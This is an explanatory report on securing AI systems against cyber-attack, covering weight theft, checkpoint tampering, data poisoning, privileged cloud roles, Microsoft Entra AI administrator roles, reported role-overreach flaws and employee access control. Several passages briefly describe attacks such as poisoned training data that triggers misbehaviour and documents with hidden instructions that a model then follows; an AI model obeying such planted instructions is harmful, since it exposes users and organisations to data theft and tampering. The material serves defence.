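# Protecting AI systems from cyber-attack through privileged roles, employee access control and security infrastructure

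## What has to be protected in an AI system, and who can reach it

An AI system consists of a model and the data, code, servers, settings and connections people use to train and use it. Protecting it from cyber-attack is mostly ordinary computer security. An organisation decides which accounts may change the system, what each employee may reach, and whose machines it runs on. The job is harder than protecting a payroll database for two reasons. An AI system contains assets that older software lacks, most importantly the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. A single question to the model also passes through many programs before an answer comes back, and each program has its own administrators.

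Two different kinds of organisation have AI systems to protect. A few laboratories build the strongest models and hold files that foreign intelligence services may want. Far more firms, hospitals and public bodies run someone else's model on their own customers' data.

### What an attacker gains from each part

An attacker can steal an asset, tamper with it or shut it down, and what the attacker gains varies greatly between assets.

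Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, often billions or trillions of them. Whoever copies them can run the model without its owner's monitoring or rules of use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on this one asset, largely for economic reasons. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the stolen file may reveal, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Smaller models can be worth stealing for what they reveal. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an interview with two of the RAND authors, gives the example of a fraud-detection model, which a criminal with a copy can study to work out how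 it catches fraud and how to get past it.

Tampering with weights is hard to spot because nobody can check a trillion numbers by reading them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, describes an insider who alters a checkpoint (a saved copy of a half-trained model) and then forces the training run to restart, so that it continues from the altered copy. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre issued in March 2026 with agencies in seven other countries, describes a cruder attack, in which a model file contains malicious code that runs on the server when somebody loads the file.

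Model weights do not always need to be kept secret. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. A firm that runs a public model therefore has no need to keep the weights secret, unless it has trained them further on its own records. It still needs to know that nobody has swapped the file.

Training data often gathers sensitive records in one place, which makes it a target for theft. Some attacks need no direct access to the data, because they recover training examples by querying the trained model, or establish that a particular person's record was among them. Attackers can also tamper with the data, which is known as data poisoning. They can plant examples that degrade the model or make it misbehave when a certain phrase or feature appears, or they can change the mix of sources. Laboratories combine sources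 in set proportions, and the Coalition for Secure AI gives an illustrative mix of 80 per cent high-confidence sources, 15 per cent trusted news and 5 per cent forums. Anyone who can edit these proportions can raise the share of a source they have already corrupted.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to code and research methods. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen training method takes longer to be useful, but a thief who already has computers, data and engineers can apply it to every model they build afterwards. The paper cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a few years of somebody else's methods are very valuable. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because a valuable method can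 leak through an overheard phone call, while the weights of a leading model run to terabytes. Tampering with code can hide a backdoor in the model's architecture, and the usual precaution is to have a second person review every change before training starts.

The serving software is everything that runs between the user and the weights, such as the filters that screen questions and answers, the cache that stores earlier answers for reuse, and the programs that spread traffic over many copies of the model. An attacker gains little by stealing this software but a lot by controlling it. They could switch off the filters for chosen users without security monitoring detecting anything unusual, and one false entry in the cache can reach several users.

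System prompts and safety settings are smaller still. A system prompt is the text that an operator places before each conversation to set the model's tone, rules and limits. An attacker who reads it learns which rules to work around, and one who can edit it can change the system's behaviour for everybody in seconds, without touching the weights. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, therefore calls for developers to keep an audit log of changes to system prompts.

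Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to identify themselves. Attackers want them for the access they give, often to business data connected to the model. Many organisations let the model look things up in customer files, contracts or email through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the text the model receives. Stealing that data is an ordinary data breach, but tampering with it is a less familiar threat, because a document can contain hidden instructions that the model then follows.

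An attacker may shut down an AI system to collect a ransom or to cause disruption. Flooding the service with requests stops it temporarily, but deleting the model's weights can stop it permanently unless a copy exists somewhere the attacker's account cannot reach. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint advice from the US National Security Agency and six other agencies in five countries, recommends storing every release in a tamper-proof archive and preparing an automatic return to the last good version.

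### One question and the seven accounts around it

Suppose an insurance company downloads a public model, trains it further on old claim files, and runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider. A claims handler asks the assistant to summarise a customer's file. The route below follows the components that the Coalition for Secure AI describes, with the people added.

The handler is an ordinary employee with no administrative powers, but the handler, or anyone who steals the handler's login, can ask about customers unrelated to the handler's work. Employees can also affect each other's answers. If one uploads a document with instructions buried in it, the model may follow those instructions while answering a colleague.

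The application puts the question through a filter, adds the system prompt and fetches matching passages from the claims archive. An application administrator controls all of this and could loosen the filter, rewrite the prompt or connect another database. Fetching needs particular care because applications commonly do it through their own account, which can read the whole archive. Unless the software checks the handler's rights again at that point, the assistant will quote files that the handler could not have opened directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report growing concern among security staff at the leading laboratories that internal coding assistants may similarly show restricted research to people without clearance for it.

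The question next reaches the cluster, the group of servers that runs the model. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a cluster, and its built-in "cluster-admin" role gives effectively unlimited access, as Red Hat's *5 Kubernetes RBAC mistakes you must avoid* warns. An administrator with that role could replace the filter with one that records every question, read the credentials that programs on the cluster use, or stop the service. Some accounts with modest rights can be used to gain more, and Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* urges administrators to learn where this can happen.

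The running copy of the model loaded its weights from the model registry, which stores approved versions. The registry's owner decides which file counts as approved and could substitute another. The insurer would probably not notice unless its servers verify a cryptographic signature before they load anything. A machine-learning engineer produced the file by choosing the training records and running the extra training, and quite possibly also ran the tests the insurer used to judge the result. If nobody else can reproduce those tests, a bad model can go into use on the basis of faked scores.

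The cloud administrator works at a level beneath all of them and holds the insurer's master account with the cloud provider. This person can typically copy disks, create accounts, take on any of the roles above, switch off the logs that would record these actions, and delete everything. Suppliers can also reach the system, including the cloud company, the maker of the original model, and the volunteers who maintain an open-source library deep in the serving software. Most of them never appear in the insurer's list of users. ETSI requires organisations that work with an external provider to carry out due diligence on it, which is sensible but much weaker than having control over the provider.

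A firm that only subscribes to a hosted chatbot has fewer things to protect and configure, because the supplier holds the weights, the registry and the cluster. The firm must therefore place more trust in the supplier. The NSA and its partners state that their advice does not apply to such firms.

### The vocabulary of access control

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what they may do. The claims handler logs in to authenticate, and a separate authorisation check determines whether they may open a particular customer's file. Even perfect authentication does not limit what an employee can do if their permissions are too broad.

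Under role-based access control (RBAC), an organisation attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. For example, everyone with the role "machine-learning engineer" may start a training run, but nobody with that role alone may approve a release. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies rules about the person, device, data and circumstances to each request, so the same engineer might be able to read claim files only from a company laptop and only after customers' names have been removed. The NSA and its partners accept RBAC for AI systems but prefer ABAC where an organisation can manage it. Adopting either model does not by itself ensure tight permissions. When Kubernetes moved from an attribute-based scheme to RBAC, Red Hat suspects that some administrators kept their old loose permissions by granting the cluster-admin role widely.

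Least privilege means that every account has only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For example, the program that answers claims questions can read the weights but cannot overwrite them. Just-in-time access enforces the time limit by giving administrators a privileged role on request and removing it after a set period. The cluster administrator might get two hours to repair a failed model server, then return to ordinary permissions.

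Other measures protect the login. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture and reuse, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine site. If an engineer types a password into a forged cloud login page, the attacker gets the password but still cannot log in. A privileged access workstation is a separate computer used only for administration. The owner of the model registry, for example, reads email on one laptop and approves releases on another, which keeps a malicious attachment away from the registry. The NSA and its partners recommend phishing-resistant authentication for access generally and separate workstations for administrators.

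None of this stops a dishonest administrator who has a valid login, the right role and the proper machine. Multi-party authorisation addresses that threat most directly by requiring two or more authorised people to approve a sensitive action, so no engineer, however senior, can copy the weights out of the registry alone. The NSA and its partners single out the weights for this kind of two-person control.

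Encryption makes a copied file useless without its key, so protection depends on who can use the key. The standard advice is to keep keys in a hardware security module, a dedicated device that guards them, away from the data they unlock. A cloud administrator who copies the insurer's disks then gets only encrypted weights, provided the same account cannot also use the module to decrypt them, a condition that is easy to overlook. The protection also lapses while the model runs, because ordinary servers must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Engineers hope to close that gap with confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even during use.

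Zero trust is more a principle than a product. A system that follows it checks every request and doesn't trust a user or device just because of where it is on the network. The insurer's model server is inside the company's own network, but it still has to prove its identity to the claims archive, as a stranger's laptop would. The NSA and its partners describe this approach as one that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred".

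### RAND's attackers and security levels

Each of these measures takes time and adds inconvenience, so the number an organisation needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on the class of attacker each should stop.

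| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Who this includes | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers after easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
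| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, whereas one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Insiders first appear at SL3, so a firm can meet SL2 in full without having planned for threats from its own staff, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The scale measures only protection against theft, so a laboratory could reach SL4 and still lack good protection against poisoned training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set up a parallel scale for research methods, and an organisation need not aim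 for the same level on both. In their hypothetical example, one pursues level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its methods because it judges the weights the likelier target.

The levels are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Eleven of them go through accounts, passwords or the access-control system. The other 27 include software flaws, bribery, bugged equipment, corrupted suppliers and armed break-ins. Permissions therefore can't block many of the routes, though the count doesn't show which routes attackers use most. For research methods, the list grows to 44 vectors. The experts judged some of the most ordinary ones, such as exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, feasible even for an OC1 amateur.

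These ratings are expert judgement. Most of the 38 vectors have a documented real-world use, but their feasibility scores are roughly the middle of the experts' opinions. The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about states, so SL4 and SL5 are less well supported than the lower levels.

### Five views and two disputes

Security specialists draw different conclusions from this, most of which fall into five views. The first is that AI needs few new controls, and that organisations should extend their ordinary administrator roles to models, registries and prompts, and run those roles properly. The second is that organisations should limit and check each employee's access, because most people who touch an AI system are not administrators. The third is that model weights need far stricter protection than anything else the organisation owns. The fourth is that a strong enough attacker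 will get past permissions, so organisations should rely on hardware and buildings to protect the system when that happens. The fifth is that each AI agent, a program in which a model takes actions by itself, should be treated as a privileged account with its own identity and limits.

Many organisations hold several of these views at once. The disagreements are about whose infrastructure to trust and which attacker to plan for. A big cloud provider usually has better security staff than its customers, but those customers have to trust administrators they will never meet. Defences that would frustrate a thousand specialists with a billion dollars would severely disrupt the work of an insurer whose most likely problem is a stolen password.

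## The case for extending ordinary administrator roles to AI

The simplest course for such an insurer is to run its AI system the way a competent IT department already runs email and payroll. People who hold this view see AI as another workload, made up of programs and files on servers that only a few accounts can change. Organisations have decades of practice at controlling such accounts. Proponents argue that applying the same controls properly to models, prompts and agents stops most attacks, and that a company that neglects them will gain little from more exotic defences.

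On its project page *COSAiS Use Cases*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes managing AI risk "using methods similar to those required for any type of software". The NSA and its partner agencies also hold that ordinary IT security requirements apply to AI systems. Microsoft thinks AI creates management duties that do not fit traditional IT jobs, but it handles them in the usual way, with a separate role for each duty in the directory a company already uses.

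None of the three supports the claim about "most attacks" with a count of attacks. The claim is a judgement carried over from ordinary IT, and it depends heavily on the condition "properly applied".

### What the NSA and its partners ask of administrators

The agencies' joint advice came out on 15 April 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Besides the strong logins, separate workstations and two-person control of weights already described, the advice contains a good deal about who should be in charge.

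The NSA and its partners want one person to be responsible for the cybersecurity of both the AI system and the whole organisation. This addresses a common arrangement in which a data science or marketing team sets up its own model and the security staff find out later. If a department outside IT runs the system, the agencies want that department to confirm with IT that the environment meets the organisation's standards. They also want a written record of everyone's responsibilities for the system and how each person is held accountable, which matters most where one team runs the servers and another runs the model.

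Administrators need closer monitoring than ordinary users. The agencies recommend regular compromise assessments, which look for signs of an existing intrusion, on every device used for privileged access. They recommend storing logs where nobody can alter them, so that administrators cannot erase the record of their own actions. They also suggest software that learns each account's usual behaviour and flags departures from it, chiefly to catch insiders. Security staff should be able to block a suspect account at once and, in a serious incident, cut every inbound connection to the model. Outside specialists should try to break in before the system goes live.

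This advice is sound but quite general. The agencies separate administrators from users but don't divide administrators into narrower roles, and they don't rank the measures by cost or value. They wrote mainly for organisations running externally developed models on their own premises or in private clouds, "especially those in high-threat, high-value environments". A firm deciding which staff should hold which powers needs more specific guidance.

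### Microsoft's 19 duties

Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* is the most detailed attempt to supply it. It lists 19 responsibilities that AI creates for a company using Microsoft's cloud and recommends one or more roles for each. The roles belong to Microsoft Entra, the directory that holds the company's accounts.

Some administrator duties are new. An AI Administrator manages the settings of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and approves agents that work with it. An Agent ID Administrator creates, disables and deletes the accounts that agents use, while an Agent ID Developer can only register new agents and owns the ones it registers. Other duties existed before but now affect AI. A SharePoint Administrator has always controlled how widely staff share files, but Copilot now draws its answers from those files, so a careless sharing setting may let it quote a salary list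 to anyone who asks. Security Administrators look for misconfigurations and for attack paths, which are chains of small weaknesses an intruder could follow from one system to the next.

Microsoft's main warning concerns Global Administrator, the role that can manage everything in Entra and in every Microsoft service that relies on it. Most organisations have never assigned the newer AI roles, so the work falls to whoever already has enough permissions, usually a Global Administrator. If someone logs in with that role to change one Copilot setting, a thief who captures the session can read the company's mail, reset its passwords and create new administrators until the session ends. Accountability also suffers, because nobody has decided who is responsible for AI and an auditor cannot compare an administrator's actions with their assigned duties. Elsewhere, Microsoft advises customers to use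 the roles with the fewest permissions and to keep the number of Global Administrators small.

The list is useful, but it does not support Microsoft's claim that three roles, AI Administrator, Agent ID Administrator and Security Administrator, together cover all AI management. Microsoft's table lists 17 roles, and 12 of its 19 rows include none of the three. The three roles do cover some of those rows, since an Agent ID Administrator can also register agents, and a Security Administrator can do the monitoring that the table assigns to read-only roles. But the table assigns SharePoint sharing, the deployment of AI apps to staff devices and the management of Copilot Studio (the tool for building agents) to three other administrators. A company that assigned only the three recommended roles would eventually need somebody to change a sharing setting, and the person who could do it would probably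 be a Global Administrator.

Security Administrator also appears in five of the 19 rows: risk triage, cloud misconfigurations, model inventory, connections between agents and outside tools, and the discovery of AI apps that staff use without permission. The available roles are too broad to separate these duties. An analyst whose only task is to list the models the company runs would receive a role that allows changes to security settings across Entra and Office 365.

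The AI Administrator has the opposite problem. Holders of that role can approve an agent, but in Microsoft's security dashboard for AI they can't see misconfigurations, attack paths, the company's models, cloud security risks, or the servers that connect agents to outside tools. They therefore can't check whether an agent opens a route to the customer database and have to ask a colleague who can. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who that colleague is. According to the role guidance, Security Administrators and Global Readers have full visibility. According to the documentation for the dashboard, which is still in preview, all the data is reserved for Global Administrators by default. Anyone blocked by that default has a reason to go back to the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft wants them to avoid.

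### How a just-in-time role works

Narrower roles limit what a stolen account can do, and just-in-time access limits how long it has that access. Microsoft recommends just-in-time access for all the privileged AI roles, through an Entra tool called Privileged Identity Management. For example, a systems administrator who has to approve an agent requested by the claims department would activate the necessary role for a limited time.

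1. Some months earlier, a person with authority over roles made the systems administrator eligible for the AI Administrator role. Eligibility gives no power by itself, so the administrator's everyday account can read email and little else.
2. The administrator asks the tool to switch the role on and gives a reason, such as the name of the agent.
3. A second person receives the request and approves or refuses it.
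4. The role comes on for a fixed period and then lapses without anybody having to remember to remove it. Microsoft's guidance gives no number of hours, so the company must choose one.
5. The tool logs the request and the approval, which lets a colleague compare the stated reason with the changes the administrator actually made.
6. Every quarter, the company checks whether each person still needs each role and removes the eligibility of those who don't.

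A thief can use a permanently active administrator role for all 168 hours of the week. If the role is active only for the two hours a week the administrator needs it, the exposure falls to just over 1 per cent of that. Someone who steals the password at any other time gets an account without the role's privileges and must ask one of the victim's colleagues to grant them.

That protection depends on the colleague who approves the request. A thief in control of the account can send a request too, and an approver who accepts everything will only delay the thief briefly. Changes made while the role is active also remain after it expires. If an administrator uses two legitimate hours to add a second password to some other powerful account, that password will still work a month later. The log records the change, but nobody will act on it unless someone reads the log.

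A change Microsoft made in 2026 gives companies a good reason to review administrator roles every quarter. *Update to the AI Administrator role in Microsoft 365* (Asböck, 2026) reports that Microsoft widened the role, with the rollout due to finish by late March. Holders gained power over agents and the credentials that agents use, and could now consent to an agent's access on behalf of the whole organisation. The notice to customers, reproduced as Microsoft's *MC1245636*, told companies that objected to remove the role from the people concerned. Hands On Tek's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, another copy of the notice, lists application permissions that still need a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator, who controls who holds other roles. Even so, an employee who received the role in January to adjust Copilot settings could by April approve an agent's access for everybody, without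 anyone at the company having decided to allow it. A firm that reviews its roles on the first of January and April would have caught this within days, while one that reviews in March and June would have taken two months.

Entra Diff's *What's new in Microsoft Entra RBAC documentation* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, records further changes: a new AI Reader role in April, a decision in May to class Identity Governance Administrator as privileged, and updates in June to the AI Administrator, the AI Reader and two agent roles. Topedia's *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* reports that the register of agents was also due to move out of Entra on 1 May, which affects another of the 19 rows. Entra Diff's *Ai Reader* (2026) shows that Microsoft marks the AI Reader role as privileged even though it cannot change anything. That seems right, since a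 complete view of how a company has set up Copilot is very useful to somebody planning to misuse it.

### Four administrators in a company of 300

A company of 300 people might use Copilot, have a handful of agents it built itself and run one model in Microsoft's cloud. Its IT department might consist of a head of IT, a systems administrator, a security engineer and a developer. All 19 duties must be assigned to someone, and one reasonable division is as follows.

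| Person | Duties from Microsoft's list | Roles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Head of IT | Reviews of agents' access; read-only monitoring | Identity Governance Administrator, Global Reader |
| Systems administrator | Copilot settings and approval of agents; agent accounts; agent register; permissions for AI apps; Copilot Studio; SharePoint sharing; AI apps on staff devices | AI Administrator, Agent ID Administrator, Agent Registry Administrator, Application Administrator, Power Platform Administrator, SharePoint Administrator, Intune Administrator |
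| Security engineer | Risk triage; cloud misconfigurations; model inventory; agents' connections to outside tools; unsanctioned AI apps; data-protection rules; alerts; login conditions for agents and AI apps; network traffic | Security Administrator, Compliance Administrator, Security Operator, Conditional Access Administrator, Global Secure Access Administrator |
| Developer | Registering new agents | Agent ID Developer |

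The developer has only one of the 19 duties because whoever builds an agent should not also approve it. A developer with both powers could write an agent that reads the payroll folder, consent to its access and put it into service without any colleague looking at it. Giving the developer the AI Administrator role, as a small department might do to save time, has become considerably more dangerous since the March change.

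Granting roles must also be kept separate from using them. Microsoft's list omits the most important role for this, the Privileged Role Administrator, who can manage role assignments and, according to Microsoft's reference list of roles, "all aspects of Privileged Identity Management". Whoever holds it could make themselves eligible for any role and then turn off the approval step. In this company, the role goes to the head of IT, who is also the single accountable person that the NSA and its partners ask for, and who approves the others' requests. The head of IT should not be eligible for the AI Administrator role or any of the systems administrator's other roles, and the security engineer should approve the head of IT's own activations, so that the arrangement doesn't depend entirely on the head of IT's account.

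The systems administrator makes changes and the security engineer monitors the systems. These jobs need different people because an administrator who reads the only copy of the alerts can ignore the ones about themselves. This separation usually breaks down when the security engineer goes on holiday and the systems administrator, who knows the systems best, fills in, leaving nobody independent to monitor them. It is better for the head of IT to activate the Security Operator role and read the alerts, even with less expertise. The company also needs a second approver to cover the first one's holidays, or staff will soon ask for permanent roles.

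The duties are still unevenly divided. The security engineer has nine of the 19 and the systems administrator has seven, including control of both the agents and the files that agents can read. Four people cannot separate the duties cleanly, so the company has to rely on approval and logs where one person holds duties that should be separate. A legal or compliance officer could take one duty out of IT by setting the data-protection rules. The company should also keep a couple of Global Administrator accounts for emergencies, such as a failure of the approval tool, with the credentials locked away and an alert on every use. None of the roles in the table should go to an agent, and Microsoft blocks agents from many of the most powerful ones.

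### Built-in roles that reached too far

This planning assumes that a role grants only the access its name and description indicate. Security firms have repeatedly found roles that granted more than that on the big cloud platforms for building and running models.

Most of the findings concern accounts that belong to programs. When an engineer starts a training job in the cloud, the job usually runs under its own machine account, which the platform creates with default permissions. If that account has more permissions than the engineer, the engineer or someone who has stolen the engineer's login may be able to use those permissions through the job. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

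The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025) reported Amazon's case in May 2025. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* describes how the quick setup for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, created a role that could read and write almost every storage area in the customer's account. Other Amazon services keep their own scripts in that storage, so the role could also tamper with those scripts. In Aqua's demonstration, a model downloaded from a public site contained code that tampered with them as soon as somebody deployed the model. Amazon maintained that the services were operating as expected, but it narrowed the defaults and emailed affected customers, who still had to correct their existing roles. Aqua found a similar default in Ray, a widely used open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines, and had received no reply from its maintainers when it published.

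Orca Security reported a comparable weakness in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning in July 2025. An account that could only write to the service's storage could run its own code with the service's identity. With a certain default setting on, Orca gained the highest rights over the customer's whole subscription. By Orca's count, at least a third of Azure customers use the service. Microsoft replied that this was intended, because it treats access to that storage as equivalent to access to the computers that run the jobs. It still changed the service so that jobs run from a saved snapshot of their code, rewrote the documentation and promised to turn off the default setting in a later version. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a flaw in the same service, since fixed, that let the Reader role run code.

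Google's Vertex AI platform had already needed fixes after Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found ways to gain extra privileges and copy models out of it. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson reported in *Double Agent* that someone with the read-only Viewer role could take full control of the main machine in one type of cluster, and through it read and write the customer's storage and databases. However, the credentials gained this way could not be used to change anyone's permissions. Google told them that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

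In March, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed that the default account behind an agent deployed on Vertex AI could read all the storage in the customer's project and some of Google's own restricted software (The Hacker News, 2026). Google told the researchers that other controls prevent the account from altering that software. It revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own with narrower permissions.

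Microsoft's guidance recommends the Agent ID Administrator role, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that anyone with that role could make themselves the owner of machine accounts unrelated to agents and then log in as those accounts. In Silverfort's demonstration, the captured account held Global Administrator rights, so a company that had followed the advice to avoid Global Administrator could still have let someone gain those rights through the agent role. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 9 April (dates also given in The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft's documentation marked the role as privileged but Entra's administration screens did not, so some administrators may have assigned it too freely. Silverfort found little use of the role among its customers, but about 99 per cent of them had at least one privileged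 machine account.

These five reports, by Aqua, Orca, Shparaga and Hasson, Unit 42 and Silverfort, come from companies that sell tools or services for finding such mistakes. None describes a real victim, and in most of the demonstrations the attacker already had some access to the customer's account. The fixes are all conventional: roles with fewer permissions, a dedicated account for each program, and an alert when somebody changes who owns an account. The findings are a reason not to trust a vendor's roles as supplied, but they do little to weaken the case for controlling AI through roles.

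They do make the work harder, because "working as intended" means the customer has to find and fix the problem. Professional researchers noticed that a read-only role on one platform led to full control of a machine. The four people in the example above would very likely have seen the word "Viewer" and not checked further.

### NIST's overlays, still unissued

NIST is working out how to apply existing security controls to AI, starting from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls on which US federal agencies build their security programmes. It plans to select controls from the catalogue and adapt them into "overlays" for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

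Progress has been slow. NIST released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and announced it in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, where it promised implementation-focused guidelines built on existing frameworks. It then aimed for a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it released an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop instead. In the outline, NIST (2026) promised public drafts of a general volume and the first overlay by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026), and final versions of the whole series in 2027 if resources allow.

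On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". At the start of December 2026 the project page listed no issued overlay and no public draft, five months after the target in the January outline. An organisation that wants to follow NIST on AI access has nothing more finished than that outline.

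The outline deals with predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures from sensor readings or one that screens job applicants. A later volume covers chatbots and other generative systems. The outline gives the view some support, because all 11 controls for which it contains draft text come from the existing catalogue. However, not all of them are things that a well-run organisation already does. Only five belong to the moderate baseline, the set that NIST prescribes for systems where a breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. The other six include measures to stop an attacker extracting information about the model, and formal analysis of the threats to it. NIST also asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

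NIST's key draft text on administrators and accounts covers least privilege. It asks organisations to work out the minimum rights for users, services, models and data pipelines, and to consider giving training pipelines, model servers and monitoring programs separate, unshared identities. Each machine account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. This limit would have ruled out the SageMaker role that could write to a customer's entire storage and the Vertex AI account that could read all of it. The draft is also more precise than the NSA's advice and covers machine accounts, which Microsoft's table of human duties mostly omits.

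The outline also assumes that an organisation already has a working security programme and has put the whole moderate baseline in place, so the overlay covers only what AI adds. NIST says it will revisit this assumption and has invited alternatives. Federal agencies are used to the baseline, but a company with four IT staff has probably never attempted it and would have to do most of the work before it could use the overlay.

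## The case for limiting and checking access employee by employee

Besides its four administrators, the example company has 296 employees who cannot change any settings but may use the assistant every day. Proponents of the second view think roles are too coarse for these employees. A role such as "engineer" covers people who work on different projects, on different laptops and with data of very different sensitivity, and it tends to give all of them as much access as the one who needs the most. Proponents want access to depend on the individual, the device, the data and the task, and they want companies to vet and monitor people more closely as their access grows.

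AI strengthens the argument because tedium used to limit the damage from broad permissions. An employee with the right to open 200,000 files would read a few hundred, but an assistant can search them all in seconds for anyone who asks. In *AI Needs Access. But How Much?*, Komadina (2026) argues that an assistant's wide reach should not pass to every employee who uses it, and that the aim is to make access "more precise rather than simply more restrictive". The article was written for Deutsche Telekom's business arm, which sells access-control services.

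### Rules about the person, the device and the data

Under attribute-based access control, the program that holds the data passes each access request to a separate decision service. The service gets the employee's team and current project from the personnel system, the laptop's ownership and update status from the device-management system, and the file's sensitivity from its label. It compares these facts with the written rules and allows or denies the request, sometimes with a condition such as a fresh login. The program then enforces the decision and logs it.

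The insurer's rule for machine-learning engineers could also require them to be working on the claims project, in addition to using a company laptop and opening only files with names removed. The table compares that rule with a plain "machine-learning engineer" role.

| Request | Under the role alone | Under the attribute rule |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer on the claims project opens nameless files on a company laptop | Allowed | Allowed |
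| The same engineer opens them on a personal tablet | Allowed | Refused because of the device |
| The same engineer opens the original files, with names | Allowed | Refused because of the data |
| A colleague with the same role, working on marketing, opens nameless files | Allowed | Refused because of the task |

The insurer could solve the problem of the marketing colleague by creating a narrower role for engineers on the claims project, but each further distinction multiplies the number of roles. Ten teams, six projects and three grades of data give 180 combinations, and somebody has to maintain them all.

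Attribute rules also have drawbacks. They depend on accurate data, so if managers forget to update the project field, the system will refuse people who should have access and admit people who shouldn't. They also make it harder to find out who can open a given folder. An auditor can look up role-based access in a list, but has to run attribute rules for every employee and device, and the results may change within hours. A sensible compromise is to use roles for most things and save attribute rules for the data that would do the most harm if it leaked.

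### From the first day to the last

An employee's permissions should change automatically with their personnel record. When somebody joins, adding their record should create an account with email and the files their team uses. They should get access to AI tools separately, for a stated purpose.

Transfers cause more trouble. A claims handler who moves to marketing gets the marketing files at once, because the new job requires them, but keeps access to the claims archive because that inconveniences nobody. After three such moves, the handler can read four departments' files, and so can the assistant acting for the handler. It is safer to cancel all the old access on transfer, with a short overlap if the old manager asks for one. Komadina describes the same build-up in AI applications, which may start out connected to two systems and end up connected to ten.

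When an employee leaves, the company has to close their account the same day. It also has to find anything they set up that works without that login, such as scheduled jobs, keys and agents. That search is quick only if every item already has a named owner.

Periodic reviews are supposed to catch what these steps miss, but a manager who receives a list of 90 permissions with names they don't understand may approve them all, since a refusal might stop somebody's work. Reviews work better if the list shows when each person last used each permission, and if permissions expire unless confirmed.

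Shared API keys defeat most employee-by-employee limits and checks. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to a model's supplier to identify the customer. Suppose 12 developers share one key, saved in a settings file. If somebody uses it to send customer records to the model, the log shows only the key, so the person responsible could be any of the 12 or anybody else who has seen the file. When a developer leaves, the company ought to replace the key, but that breaks every program that uses it, so companies tend to delay it. With individual keys, the company can give each developer a spending limit and a list of permitted models, and can cancel one developer's key without affecting the others. Short-lived tokens, which developers get by logging in and which expire within hours, are better still.

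Logs need to identify individual employees for the same reason. If the assistant reads the claims archive through its own account, the archive's log will attribute thousands of requests a day to "assistant" without showing which employee made them. A useful entry names both the employee and the assistant and lists the documents fetched. Recording the question would also help an investigator, but people ask assistants about sick leave and how to make a complaint, so the log would become sensitive.

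### What the assistant may find for each person

Most employees will encounter per-person access limits through the assistant that searches company files. A well-built assistant fetches only passages that the employee asking is allowed to read, roughly as follows.

1. Indexing software reads the company's documents through a powerful account, cuts them into passages and stores with each passage a list of the people and groups who may open the original.
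2. An employee asks a question, and the assistant passes the employee's identity to the search along with the question.
3. The search considers only passages whose list includes that employee. Filtering has to come before ranking. If the search picks the 20 best passages first and then discards the forbidden ones, an employee may be left with none, although useful permitted passages stood a little lower down.
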